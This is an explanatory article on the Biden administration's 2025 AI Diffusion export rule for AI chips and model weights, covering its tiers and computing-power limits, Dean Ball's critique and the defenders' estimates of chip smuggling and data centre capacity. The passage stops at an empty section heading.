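# Dean Ball and the Dispute over the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule

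## What the AI Diffusion Rule required

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export regulation that set worldwide limits on sales of advanced AI chips and transfers of the most capable closed AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS announced the rule on 13 January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, and published it on 15 January. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

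The Trump administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply with it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The dispute over the rule has continued since then. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional and later served in the Trump White House, criticised the rule as the product of a regulatory process that keeps generating more rules. Its defenders thought the United States needed it to stop chips reaching China through third countries.

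### From a control on China to a control on everyone

Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips running together for months. Nvidia designs most of those chips, and very few factories can make them. A government can count chips and stop them at a border much more easily than it can ideas or software. US law also applies to many chips made abroad, because the factories use American technology.

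BIS first used this power against China in October 2022, when it began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. BIS said it was acting because China could use the chips to speed up military decisions, improve weapons design and run mass surveillance.

The 2022 limits applied to a chip only if it exceeded two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 with the connection speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and then with the H800, a similar modification of the faster H100. Both kept the processing power that matters for AI, and both were legal to sell in China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection threshold and judged chips on processing power and on processing power per unit of chip area. It also extended the licence requirement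 to more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and to subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world.

BIS wrote in the 2025 rule that Chinese companies had still got around its controls by buying chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover. It cited open-source reporting but did not estimate the scale of these purchases.

The rule was meant partly to stop diversion, the movement of chips to buyers who may not lawfully have them. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, described its other purpose as ensuring that "frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied ...". This second purpose was the larger change from earlier controls, which had kept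 even small numbers of chips from hostile states. The new rule also limited how many chips a friendly or neutral state could accumulate.

### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but waived or eased that requirement depending on where the chips were going and who owned the buyer. Commentators call the resulting groups tiers.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 others. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A company with both its headquarters and its data centre in this group could buy chips without a licence if it certified that it would not pass them on to outsiders or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models.

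Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule kept the existing chip restrictions on these places, and BIS would normally refuse a licence.

Tier 2 covered all other countries, including India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland, as well as Poland and Portugal, which are members of both NATO and the European Union. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* gives the total as about 120 countries, but subtracting the other two lists from the world's roughly 195 states leaves closer to 150.

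The rule's restrictions depended on a company's ownership as well as its location. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany counted as Chinese. An Indian company building a data centre in Germany could not use the tier 1 exception because it was headquartered outside the tier 1 countries.

### How the rule measured computing power

Almost everything that follows turns on one unit. BIS expressed its limits as total processing performance (TPP), which works across different makes and generations of chip:

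TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2, and the speeds on their data sheets already include that doubling. The score is therefore the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers gets the same score at both lengths. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

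The worldwide requirement covered any single chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if it had enough processing power for its size. The A100, released in 2020, and the A800 both score 4,992, just above the 4,800 threshold.

Nvidia's specification for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros in the calculation, which the rule does not count. Without sparsity the speed is 1,979 trillion, and multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives 15,832 TPP. As a rough check, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) lists the H200, which has the same processing speed and more memory, as an example of a chip below 21,000 TPP. The smallest of the rule's main limits, 26.9 million TPP a year for a single buyer, was therefore equivalent to 1,699 H100s, the source of the commonly quoted 1,700.

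The B200, from Nvidia's next generation, is specified at 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, or 36,000 TPP. The same 26.9 million TPP covers 747 B200s.

| Limit | TPP | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance per buyer, each year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 in total | 790 million | 49,900 | 21,900 |
| Country cap doubled after government assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 43,900 |
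| National validated end user, per country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 17,600 |
| National validated end user, per country, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 319,900 | 140,700 |

The numbers drop from the third column to the fourth because a B200 is more powerful than an H100: 747 B200s have the same nominal computing power as 1,699 H100s. A fixed cap therefore stays the same in absolute terms, but it shrinks relative to what the leading developers own, since they keep buying chips. The H100 figures are also close to round numbers, which suggests that officials picked numbers of H100s and converted them afterwards.

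### What a tier 2 buyer could get

A university or small company in tier 2 would mostly have used the yearly allowance, which let it buy up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year without a licence. The buyer certified that it was within the limit, and the exporter sent the certificate to BIS. The allowance did not cover sales through distributors, and it treated a corporate group as one buyer. Chips bought under it did not count towards the country's cap.

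Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a cap for each country of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100 equivalents. BIS would presume in favour of approval until a country's licensed chips reached the cap, then refuse further applications.

The rule's operative clause, which has legal force, sets a single cap "for the period from 2025 to 2027" and describes it as a cumulative installed base, with no fresh quota each January. One sentence in the preamble, however, refers to adding up licences "in a given calendar year", which can make the cap seem annual. Chips exported before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke or left the country freed up room. A government that gave Washington satisfactory security assurances could have its cap raised by as much as 100%, but no country was listed as having done so on the day the rule was published.

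Anyone planning a very large data centre instead needed validated end user status, which lets a company that BIS has approved in advance receive chips without a licence for each order. BIS had created this status for data centres in October 2024, and the 2025 rule split it into two types.

Companies from tier 1 and tier 2 could apply for national validated end user status, one country at a time. Each holder could build up to a ceiling that rose every quarter through 2025 and 2026, from 633 million TPP to 4.27 billion, and then to 5.064 billion for 2027. The ceilings applied to each company separately, and chips installed under them did not count toward the country cap. Three approved companies in Brazil could therefore have had almost a million H100 equivalents in total by 2027, in a country with a nominal cap of 50,000. Descriptions of the rule that mention only the country cap make it look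 much stricter than it was on paper, though nobody found out how many companies would have won approval. BIS wrote that it had set the ceilings about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

Universal validated end user status was for companies with headquarters in tier 1, which in practice meant above all the big American cloud providers. One authorisation covered data centres anywhere outside tier 3, subject to limits on where the company put its computing power:

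- no more than 25% of the total outside tier 1;
- no more than 7% in any single country outside tier 1;
- for American companies, at least 50% inside the United States.

An American company with a million H100 equivalents would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in tier 2 countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so reaching the 250,000 limit would have taken at least four countries. Because the limits were shares of the company's total, it could have built more in Malaysia or the Gulf if it also built more in the United States.

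Holders of either status had to report their chips to BIS twice a year, remove Chinese-made AI chips from their supply chains, vet staff for ties to tier 3 governments, and meet the security standard that the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. Server rooms could not have windows. Three of the security provisions, on facilities, cybersecurity and personnel, had a later deadline of 15 January 2026. Holders also needed permission to train models above the rule's threshold outside tier 1.

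### The control on model weights

That threshold belongs to the other half of the rule, the controls on model weights, which had no precedent in the chip controls. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Someone who obtains a copy can run the model without the developer's knowledge, remove its safeguards more easily, and send copies anywhere, so BIS reasoned that a single theft could be irreversible.

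The rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed-weight model, meaning one whose developer does not publish its weights, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. For a basic network, each training example takes about six operations per parameter (a parameter is one of the learned numbers), two to run the example through the model and four to adjust the model afterwards. With N parameters and D examples, the total is about 6ND. A language model with one trillion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, which are fragments of text.

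If H100s run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, a reasonable figure for a large training run, the 1,700 chips of a yearly allowance would need nearly five years to perform 10^26 operations. The 50,000 chips of a country cap would need about two months if one owner held them all. The yearly allowance was therefore too small to train a model of this size in a practical time. The country cap would have prevented the training of a leading model only if the chips were spread among many buyers or if leading models needed far more than 10^26 operations.

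BIS would presumptively deny a licence for the weights if the recipient was headquartered outside tier 1. Companies headquartered in tier 1 could hold the weights without a licence anywhere except tier 3, if the facility met the security conditions. The control also covered weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology. It did not restrict ordinary use, so a customer in Kenya could still query an American model over the internet.

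Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt. BIS judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of no open model that had passed 10^26 operations. Developers could also train an open model further and keep the result closed, as long as the additional training did not exceed a fixed number of operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher. The fixed number is 2 × 10^25 in the preamble but 2.5 × 10^25 in the operative note.

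Open releases could also raise the threshold for closed models. The rule exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the best published methods would need to match the most capable open model. If matching a new open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer would be exempt. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a model weaker than one they could download. The threshold could only rise, because the rule provided that later gains in training efficiency should not lower it. The developer's nationality did not matter, so a strong enough open release from a Chinese laboratory would have loosened the American control on American models.

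## Ball's case from the history of export rules

When the rule came out, Dean Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University, according to From the New World's *DEI Comes for AI in Texas*. He later advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on AI. By November 2025, when he testified to Congress in *Export Control Loopholes* (2025), he was a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

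Ball's essay *Diffusion Confusion* appeared in Hyperdimensional the week BIS announced the rule, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Unstable Diffusion* (2025) reprinted the opening on 16 January. Ball argued from history and the regulatory record. He did not estimate how many chips were reaching China, what compliance would cost or how many licences BIS could process, so most of his case depends on whether the past is similar enough to the present.

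### Textile machines and silk

Ball starts with Britain in the late eighteenth century, when it led the world in mechanised textile production. To protect that lead, Parliament banned the export of textile machines, their designs and the tools for making them. It also forbade skilled workers to emigrate and kept foreigners out of the factories.

The knowledge reached America anyway. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in the English industry, moved there and set up a mill with New England money. Francis Cabot Lowell got into British factories, memorised the machinery and took the designs home. Americans then began selling machines abroad to customers who could not easily buy British ones. Ball called the British policy "surrender, disguised as protection and nationalism", though he also wondered whether Britain had any real choice.

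The story contains two warnings, that knowledge leaks and that a country which refuses to sell leaves its customers to a rival. The rule's critics later took up the second as the worry about backfill.

The history supports Ball's point that controlled technology leaks. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short post on the historian David Jeremy's study of the years 1780 to 1843, describes a British state that could barely enforce its export bans. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could insure themselves against discovery. British officials abroad rarely identified offenders, apart from one energetic consul in Philadelphia, and the government eventually abandoned most of the restrictions as unenforceable. Ball's claim that American textile output equalled or passed Britain's within a few decades is weaker, because Britain remained the world's largest cotton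 manufacturer for most of the nineteenth century.

Chips are much harder to steal. Lowell could memorize the design of a loom, but nobody can do that with an H100, and the equipment for making one has thousands of parts, many of them advanced products from third countries. The United States also has more power over foreign companies than Britain ever had, because many of them go to great lengths to obey American export law for fear of the penalties. The analogy works better for model weights, which a thief can copy as Lowell copied a design, and better still for the know-how of training models, which the rule did not restrict. The rule also let most of the world buy American chips within limits, whereas Britain had tried to refuse everybody, so it left less of the market open to a rival.

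A reader commenting on the Hyperdimensional essay offered a different precedent, saying that Chinese dynasties had kept silk-making secret for a thousand years. Ball did not dispute this, but replied that he was unsure how strong America's position was, because fortunes in the semiconductor industry change quickly and he saw too little American investment in the next generation of the technology.

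The silk example disproves the claim that export controls always fail, but it does little to support the Diffusion Rule. China sold the cloth abroad and withheld the method, so the example is a poor guide to restricting sales of the product itself. The closest modern equivalent is selling access to a model over the internet while keeping its weights at home, which the rule did not restrict. Two hand-picked cases also cannot show how often controls work. The reader's conclusion is more useful than either precedent. It holds that rules must be strong enough to protect the lead without going beyond what a government can enforce.

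### "Rules beget rules"

The essay's core argument is that "rules beget more rules, and complexity begets more complexity". In 2023 BIS closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800 to China, but Chinese companies could still order chips through places like Singapore or rent computing power in Southeast Asia. BIS then wrote the Diffusion Rule, which added 168 pages of rules to the more than 200 from 2024. In a post on 16 January, Ball (2025) compared the growth of regulation to that of a plant or a weed.

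Ball was right that the export rules had grown. The Diffusion Rule's preamble lists six earlier chip rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS): one in October 2022, two in October 2023, and one each in April, October and December 2024. The Diffusion Rule was the seventh, and BIS called its new limits on large clusters "a logical extension" of the older controls. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) records an eighth, which took effect on 16 January 2025. That rule required chip factories to check their customers more carefully, after chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had reached Huawei.

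Ball also pointed out that the controls missed powerful chips for inference, the running of a model after training, and predicted that officials would feel obliged to address them with another rule. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls on China. The H20 has modest processing power but fast memory, which suits it to inference. The administration had reversed the restriction by August.

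Counting rules or pages still exaggerates how much the restrictions grew. The October 2024 rule created an easier route for data centres, and many pages of the Diffusion Rule contain exceptions, including one for manufacturers moving chips through their supply chains.

The weak point in Ball's case is his account of what caused the problems with the earlier rules. He wrote that they "originated, by definition, from the existence of those rules". That is true in the sense that nobody can evade a rule that does not exist, but BIS's worry about Chinese military and surveillance uses of advanced chips came before the rules. Without controls, Chinese companies would not have needed to go through Singapore, because they could have bought the same chips directly. Such a loophole is the part of the original problem that the rule failed to solve.

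The A800 is a better example for Ball, since Nvidia made it only because of where BIS had set the limits. Cloud computing falls somewhere in between. The earlier chip rules did not cover renting computing power, according to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster*, and BIS had expressed concern that China might use rented chips to undermine the controls. The controls probably increased Chinese demand for rented chips, but Chinese companies could have rented them even without the controls.

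Ball himself partly concedes that the pressure for a rule could have arisen without an earlier rule. He asks readers to imagine that, without export controls, Nvidia had sold a million of its best chips to China while American AI companies ran short. He doubts that policymakers would have tolerated this for long.

### A longer record from the Cold War

The history of CoCom is better evidence for Ball's general claim, though he did not use it. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study in the Texas National Security Review, examines this committee, which the United States and its allies used to restrict technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. CoCom's members also wanted selective controls, but their list of restricted technologies also grew. In the 1980s, the US Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

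Ball describes rules that multiply almost by themselves, "like self-replicating automata", but *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes the growth to people and circumstances. Civilian technology had military uses, so it was hard to say where the list of controlled technologies should stop. Presidents used export bans to punish Soviet conduct, such as the invasion of Afghanistan. Politicians attacked officials for anything they had left off the list. In the study, a former Biden official describes a daily fight to keep the list small against pressure from the Defense Department and other agencies.

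A simpler rule should stay simple if complexity itself causes export rules to grow, but if threats and politics drive the growth, it will come under the same pressure.

CoCom's record also shows that export controls can narrow. Its members settled on a narrow embargo in the 1960s, when the system worked reasonably well, and by the détente years of the 1970s they were making thousands of exceptions a year. Leakage also doesn't prove that controls failed. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The study is cautious about such figures because the Soviet economy was so bad at absorbing the technology it did obtain. China is much better at absorbing the technology it obtains.

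### What Congress had authorised

Jake Sullivan had described the Biden administration's policy as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a small number of technologies. Ball observed that in under 30 months the policy had turned into regulation of AI's spread around the world, "without a single member of Congress voting for anything".

Congress had not voted on the chip rules, but the Export Control Reform Act, which became law in August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill, gave the president the power to make them. That authority is broad, has no expiry date, and covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. The act also exempts these rules from the usual duty to publish a draft and take comments before a rule takes effect. BIS relied on that exemption, and invited comments until the main compliance date in May 2025.

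Ball's complaint is therefore better read as an objection to broad delegation than as a claim that BIS acted without authority. Whether the Act authorized worldwide quotas is less clear. The Act directs BIS to tailor controls to core technologies that could pose a serious security threat, and to protect American technological leadership. BIS quoted both provisions in support of the rule, but a challenger could also have used them against it. The courts never had to decide the question because the Trump administration dropped the rule.

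Ball's contrast between technocrats and elected representatives is also too simple. Many members of Congress who spoke about chip controls wanted more of them. Marco Rubio, then a senator, called the Biden administration's system "porous and ineffective".

### Could BIS have run it?

Ball called BIS "perpetually underfunded" and feared that both it and the companies it regulated would struggle. Four departments (Commerce, State, Defense and Energy) would have reviewed every large order that needed a licence. BIS would also have had to keep a running total of computing power for each country, read the approved companies' reports, and decide on complete applications for universal validated end user status within about 30 days.

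BIS expected the rule to bring only 800 extra submissions. At its figure of 29.6 minutes per application, exporters would spend about 395 hours filling in forms. That estimate leaves out the time officials would need to investigate a data centre's owners or check whether its chips were still there. Ball did not estimate that time either. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a think tank's compliance guide, expressed sympathy for the aim of closing routes to China but treated enforcement as a separate problem from tightening the rules.

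The fear is reasonable, but Ball himself gave a reason to doubt it. He thought the rule would probably simplify matters for companies planning very large data centres, because one approval would replace a series of negotiations over individual orders. The government had already found those negotiations difficult in countries such as the United Arab Emirates.

### Export standards as domestic regulation

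Ball suspected that the rule was "probably a backdoor to domestic policymaking". American companies would have to meet strict security standards wherever they stored advanced closed weights abroad, including in allied countries. He thought those standards would eventually become the norm for data centres in the United States too.

Keeping weights inside the United States is not an export, so these conditions would not have applied directly to domestic data centres. The standards would have spread to them only if companies found it easier to run one system everywhere. That sometimes happens, but companies also have a reason to apply expensive standards only where they are required.

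A provision that Ball did not discuss supports him better. BIS warned American cloud providers about training very large closed models for customers whose parent companies were based outside tier 1, even if the customer was a US subsidiary and the training took place in the United States. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model, and then apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. An export rule thus affected domestic business without standards having to spread.

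### How far the criticism went

The essay as a whole is much less hostile than its best-known lines. Ball said the rule was better than what it replaced, because it closed real gaps in enforcement, and that it helped American companies, above all the largest cloud providers, in many ways. He understood the case for some control over the world's computing power if very powerful AI was only a few years away. He thought that loosening the controls now would only help China, which had been building its own chip industry in earnest since the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei and ZTE. He could not see how the new administration would improve on the rule without a fundamentally different approach, although he thought dropping the restrictions on weights would be "an easy win". He had described the original 2022 decision as either the wisest or the most disastrous of Biden's presidency,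 and did not know which.

He also thought the rule changed little, because American companies already dominated the building of AI data centres, most of the world's AI computing power was already in the United States, and very few countries wanted hundreds of thousands of H100s. This is compatible with his description of the rule as an exceptionally broad assertion of American power, since a government can require a licence for every sale in the world and still block very few if few buyers want more than the limit.

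A rule with "little effect" in January 2025 could still have a larger effect by 2027, because the caps were fixed quantities and demand was growing quickly. Ball himself said the rule would lock in the current distribution of computing power. That would matter if the distribution would otherwise have changed, which he thought unlikely. He also worried that the rule would lock in certain assumptions, such as that top-end chips would stay scarce and that nobody would learn to train large models across scattered sites. He argued that regulators who depend on such assumptions may come to see innovation as a threat.

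Ball's description of the rule contains two errors. He described the three-year country cap as annual, which made it look three times as generous as it was. He also thought that nobody could store advanced closed weights in a tier 2 country, but American companies could have done so if they met the security conditions. Neither error weakens his argument about the growth of rules, and correcting the second strengthens his point that the rule favoured the big American cloud companies.

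In the comments, one reader took Ball to be saying that the controls were necessary to keep China from leading in AI or misusing it. Ball answered that he was sceptical of the arguments from AI safety and military supremacy, and meant only that the rules seemed "unavoidable as a political reality". His phrase "we may have no choice" was therefore a prediction about American politics, and defenders of the rule cannot count it as an endorsement. He agreed that the controls made conflict over Taiwan more likely. He also agreed with another reader's suggestion that the rule half-nationalised the big cloud companies by making them gatekeepers.

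Ball expected the rule to be burdensome and to need constant repair, but not necessarily to fail, so "unworkable" overstates his view. He feared that history might judge export controls in general as he judged the British textile laws, and "self-defeating" fits only that fear. He said almost the opposite about this rule, that it would entrench an American advantage that probably needed no help.

Other critics did make the stronger charge. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argued that the limits would reduce demand for American chips and encourage other countries to build computing systems without them. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, went further in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), calling a draft of the rule one of the most destructive regulations ever to hit the American technology industry. He complained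 of its complexity, the lack of consultation, and security standards that most commercial data centres did not meet. He wrote that the rule would shrink the global market for American chip companies by 80% and hand it to China, but showed no calculation for the figure.

Oracle sells cloud computing around the world and would have had to comply, so it had money at stake. Glueck may still be right about the cost of the security standards, which Oracle knew from experience. But readers have reason to be more cautious about his assurance that fears of diversion were unfounded because companies kept tight control of the chips they sold. Ball, who had no cloud business to protect, accepted that smuggling and purchases through third countries were real.

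No defender of the rule appears to have answered Ball by name, though defenders do discuss some of the same subjects. The most important disagreement is over his guess that the United States would have kept its lead in computing power anyway.

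## The defenders' case from estimates of smuggling and computing power

Ball guessed that most of the world's AI computing power would stay in the United States with or without the rule. The rule's defenders were less sure, and unlike Ball they offered figures for smuggled chips, the power capacity of planned data centres and the output of Chinese factories. Most of these figures are rough, and some support Ball's case.

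### Who defended the rule

The officials responsible for the rule conceded little. The National (2025) reported that Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, said the day after the announcement that the chip controls were all about impeding China's development of language models that could threaten American security. Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser in Biden's White House, argued in April 2025 that America and its allies had an extraordinary advantage in computing power and "should be careful where we send this". He rejected the complaint that the controls hurt American companies, saying Nvidia had "done just fine", according to Combs (2025). Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, acknowledged that "no rule is perfect", as Export Compliance Daily reported.

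Analysts outside government had more reservations. Two days after the rule was announced, Lennart Heim of RAND, a research institute, and Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, discussed it in *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025). Heim expected little to change for most of the world, but he thought tier 1 was too rigid because the rule didn't set out how other countries could join it. Egan thought the tiers were a diplomatic affront and doubted that an underfunded BIS could enforce them.

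Gregory Allen, who directs the AI centre at CSIS, called the rule a "break glass in case of emergency tool" in CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The emergency he meant was that AI could become as capable as people within a few years, as the heads of AI companies had told him. He also said the policy would be "a disaster" unless the government made it much easier to build power supplies for data centres in the United States.

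Paul Scharre, Egan's colleague, discussed the rule in CNAS's *Biden's Big Bet to Control AI Diffusion with Paul Scharre* (2025). His earlier projections supplied part of the technical argument, and Egan (2025) drew on them in *Global Compute and National Security*. In these projections, the most advanced models keep needing more computing power, while the cost of matching any given level of ability falls. If that is right, limits on chips can keep a country behind the leaders but cannot stop it from eventually reaching the leaders' current level.

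Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the Commerce Department in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that it "strongly supports" the rule. Anthropic had a financial interest in the rule because it uses chips and does not sell them. It wrote that a supply shortage was limiting the computing power of American laboratories, and a rule that kept more chips in the United States would have made them easier for Anthropic to get and harder for foreign rivals. Nvidia and Oracle had the opposite interest. Most of the figures in Anthropic's submission come from other people, so readers can check them, but their quality varies a good deal.

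### Smuggled chips

BIS had not said how many chips were reaching China. The best-known estimate appeared in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a month after the Trump administration abandoned the rule. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. On that estimate, smuggling would account for about 10% of the model-training computing power China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

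CNAS started with known cases of smuggling. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling, including one $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. The researchers also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. They then modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk and send part of the stock on to China. The researchers ran the model many times, each time choosing random values from plausible ranges for unknowns such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders.

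The answer depends heavily on those ranges, because nobody knows how much smuggling escapes notice. If reporters and police had found 50,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 62,500 if they detect 80% of smuggling, and 500,000 if they detect 10%. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, allows for detection rates from 10% to 80%, with a middle value of 25% based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It estimates that 169,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval of 66,000 to 440,000.

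The agreement between the two estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because Epoch AI used many of CNAS's assumptions in half of its own model. That half multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers and roughly 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, which multiply to about 118,000 chips. Reporters had at least counted sellers, but the number of chips per seller is close to a guess, with the top of the range almost sixty times the bottom.

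Still, the low end of the CNAS range is 10,000 chips, the size of the A100 cluster that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, assembled before the controls. Allen (2025) told Congress in *DeepSeek* that journalists had interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. Smugglers had copied serial numbers onto other servers to fool inspectors.

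Some of Anthropic's examples were much weaker. It cited a South Korean company that had sent 53,000 banned chips to China for $12 million. That is $226 a chip, when an H100 cost more than $20,000, so these cannot have been the kind of chips the rule controlled. It also cited a woman who hid processors in a false pregnancy bump, but she was carrying Intel chips for ordinary computers.

Smuggling was already illegal, so evidence of it mainly supports better enforcement. CNAS recommended software that lets a chip's owner prove where the chip is, rewards for whistleblowers, and a BIS budget of $313 million instead of $191 million. None of these measures requires a cap on chip exports to countries such as Brazil. The argument for a worldwide rule is that smugglers move elsewhere when controls cover only some regions. BIS restricted sales to the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, and smuggling then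 grew in Southeast Asia. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) predicted that new controls there would shift smuggling again, perhaps to India or Latin America.

But the rule itself left a gap. Eighty-three separate companies, each buying 1,699 H100s under the yearly allowance, could have imported more than 140,000 chips without a licence, although the certificates each buyer had to file would have made the scheme easier to trace. Anthropic wanted a lower allowance because of this gap. It noted that 1,700 H100s cost about $40 million, but it proposed no number and left the choice to the four departments that review licences. The Carnegie Endowment article suggested about 300 H100s, doubling each year for three years. At 300, the same scheme would need 467 companies.

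Anthropic also opposed any pause while officials revised the rule, because Chinese companies buy chips before restrictions take effect. They had ordered 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion, before the April 2025 ban on that chip.

### Rented chips

Chinese companies can use the chips without having them in China. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rents computing power from American cloud companies and from data centres in Malaysia. In CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Barath Harithas expected it to lease 628 megawatts of Malaysian capacity by 2027. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, so that capacity could run roughly 450,000 of them if it powered nothing else. That is more than three times CNAS's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024. Some of the capacity will power other equipment, and the lease figure is a forecast. Even so, renting may well matter more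 than smuggling, and it was generally legal.

The rule did little about remote access. Heim, who raised the problem in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, said in the same discussion that the rule did not cover it. CNAS's formal comment, *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), was more positive and credited the controls on model weights with limiting the risk from remote access. The two views are compatible because the weight controls reached only the largest closed models. The caps would also have limited how many chips a Malaysian company had available to rent out, whoever its customers were.

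### Where the largest data centres would be

Controls aimed at China could not stop a friendly government with money and cheap energy from attracting the largest AI data centres. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, compared this with the loss of American chip factories. The American share of world chip manufacturing fell from nearly 40% in 1990 to less than 20%, as Asian governments paid companies to build there. Anthropic put the current share at 12%. Goodrich told ChinaTalk he feared waking up in ten years and wondering "how our AI ended up in a desert". Anthropic predicted that within three to five years the United States might depend on foreign data centres for its own needs.

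Anthropic showed no calculation for this prediction, and the best figures from the time fit Ball's guess better. SemiAnalysis, a research firm whose data Harithas used, found that over 50% of the world's AI data centre capacity was in the United States and over 75% was in tier 1. It forecast that in 2027 North America would have about four times the capacity of Asia Pacific, and about four times that of Europe and the Middle East combined. That would give North America close to two-thirds of the total. These figures measure electrical capacity, which is an imperfect guide to the number of chips, and they include projects that may never open.

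The Gulf was a longer-term worry. G42, an Emirati AI company, and its data centre business Khazna had a full pipeline of 5 gigawatts, but only 406 megawatts were planned through 2027. Most of the Gulf's largest projects had not started earthworks. Chip factories are also an imperfect precedent, because a data centre in Abu Dhabi would need new American chips every few years to stay near the frontier, and Washington could refuse to supply them.

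A data center's location does not guarantee its security either. Heim noted that developers train most of the leading models in the United States, where the rule's security conditions did not apply. Thieves are more likely to steal model weights by hacking than by physically entering a data center, and American providers were also vulnerable to hacking.

The defenders also disagreed about whether chips withheld from tier 2 countries would go to America instead. Allen thought they would, because Nvidia had more buyers than chips and had not warned investors of any lost revenue. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, responding to the same argument on ChinaTalk, said the West had too few data centres to house the chips, so Nvidia would lose some sales altogether. Allen's own warning about electricity lends some support to Patel's view.

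Heim reassured tier 2 countries that hardly any of them had planned to build a cluster of 100,000 chips. Harithas thought this overlooked the rule's effect on the few with large plans, such as Malaysia, India, Indonesia and the Gulf states. Malaysia had 100 megawatts of data centre capacity in 2023 and was on course for about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027. Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion there, which would probably have exceeded the 7% limit on any one tier 2 country. This helps to explain Glueck's anger. Harithas added that forbidding a country to compete is very different from telling it that it was never going to win.

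A much narrower rule could have addressed the worry about the Gulf. CNAS advised the Trump administration to keep "cap-like restrictions" on countries that could overtake the United States, and named only the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

### What access to American chips could buy

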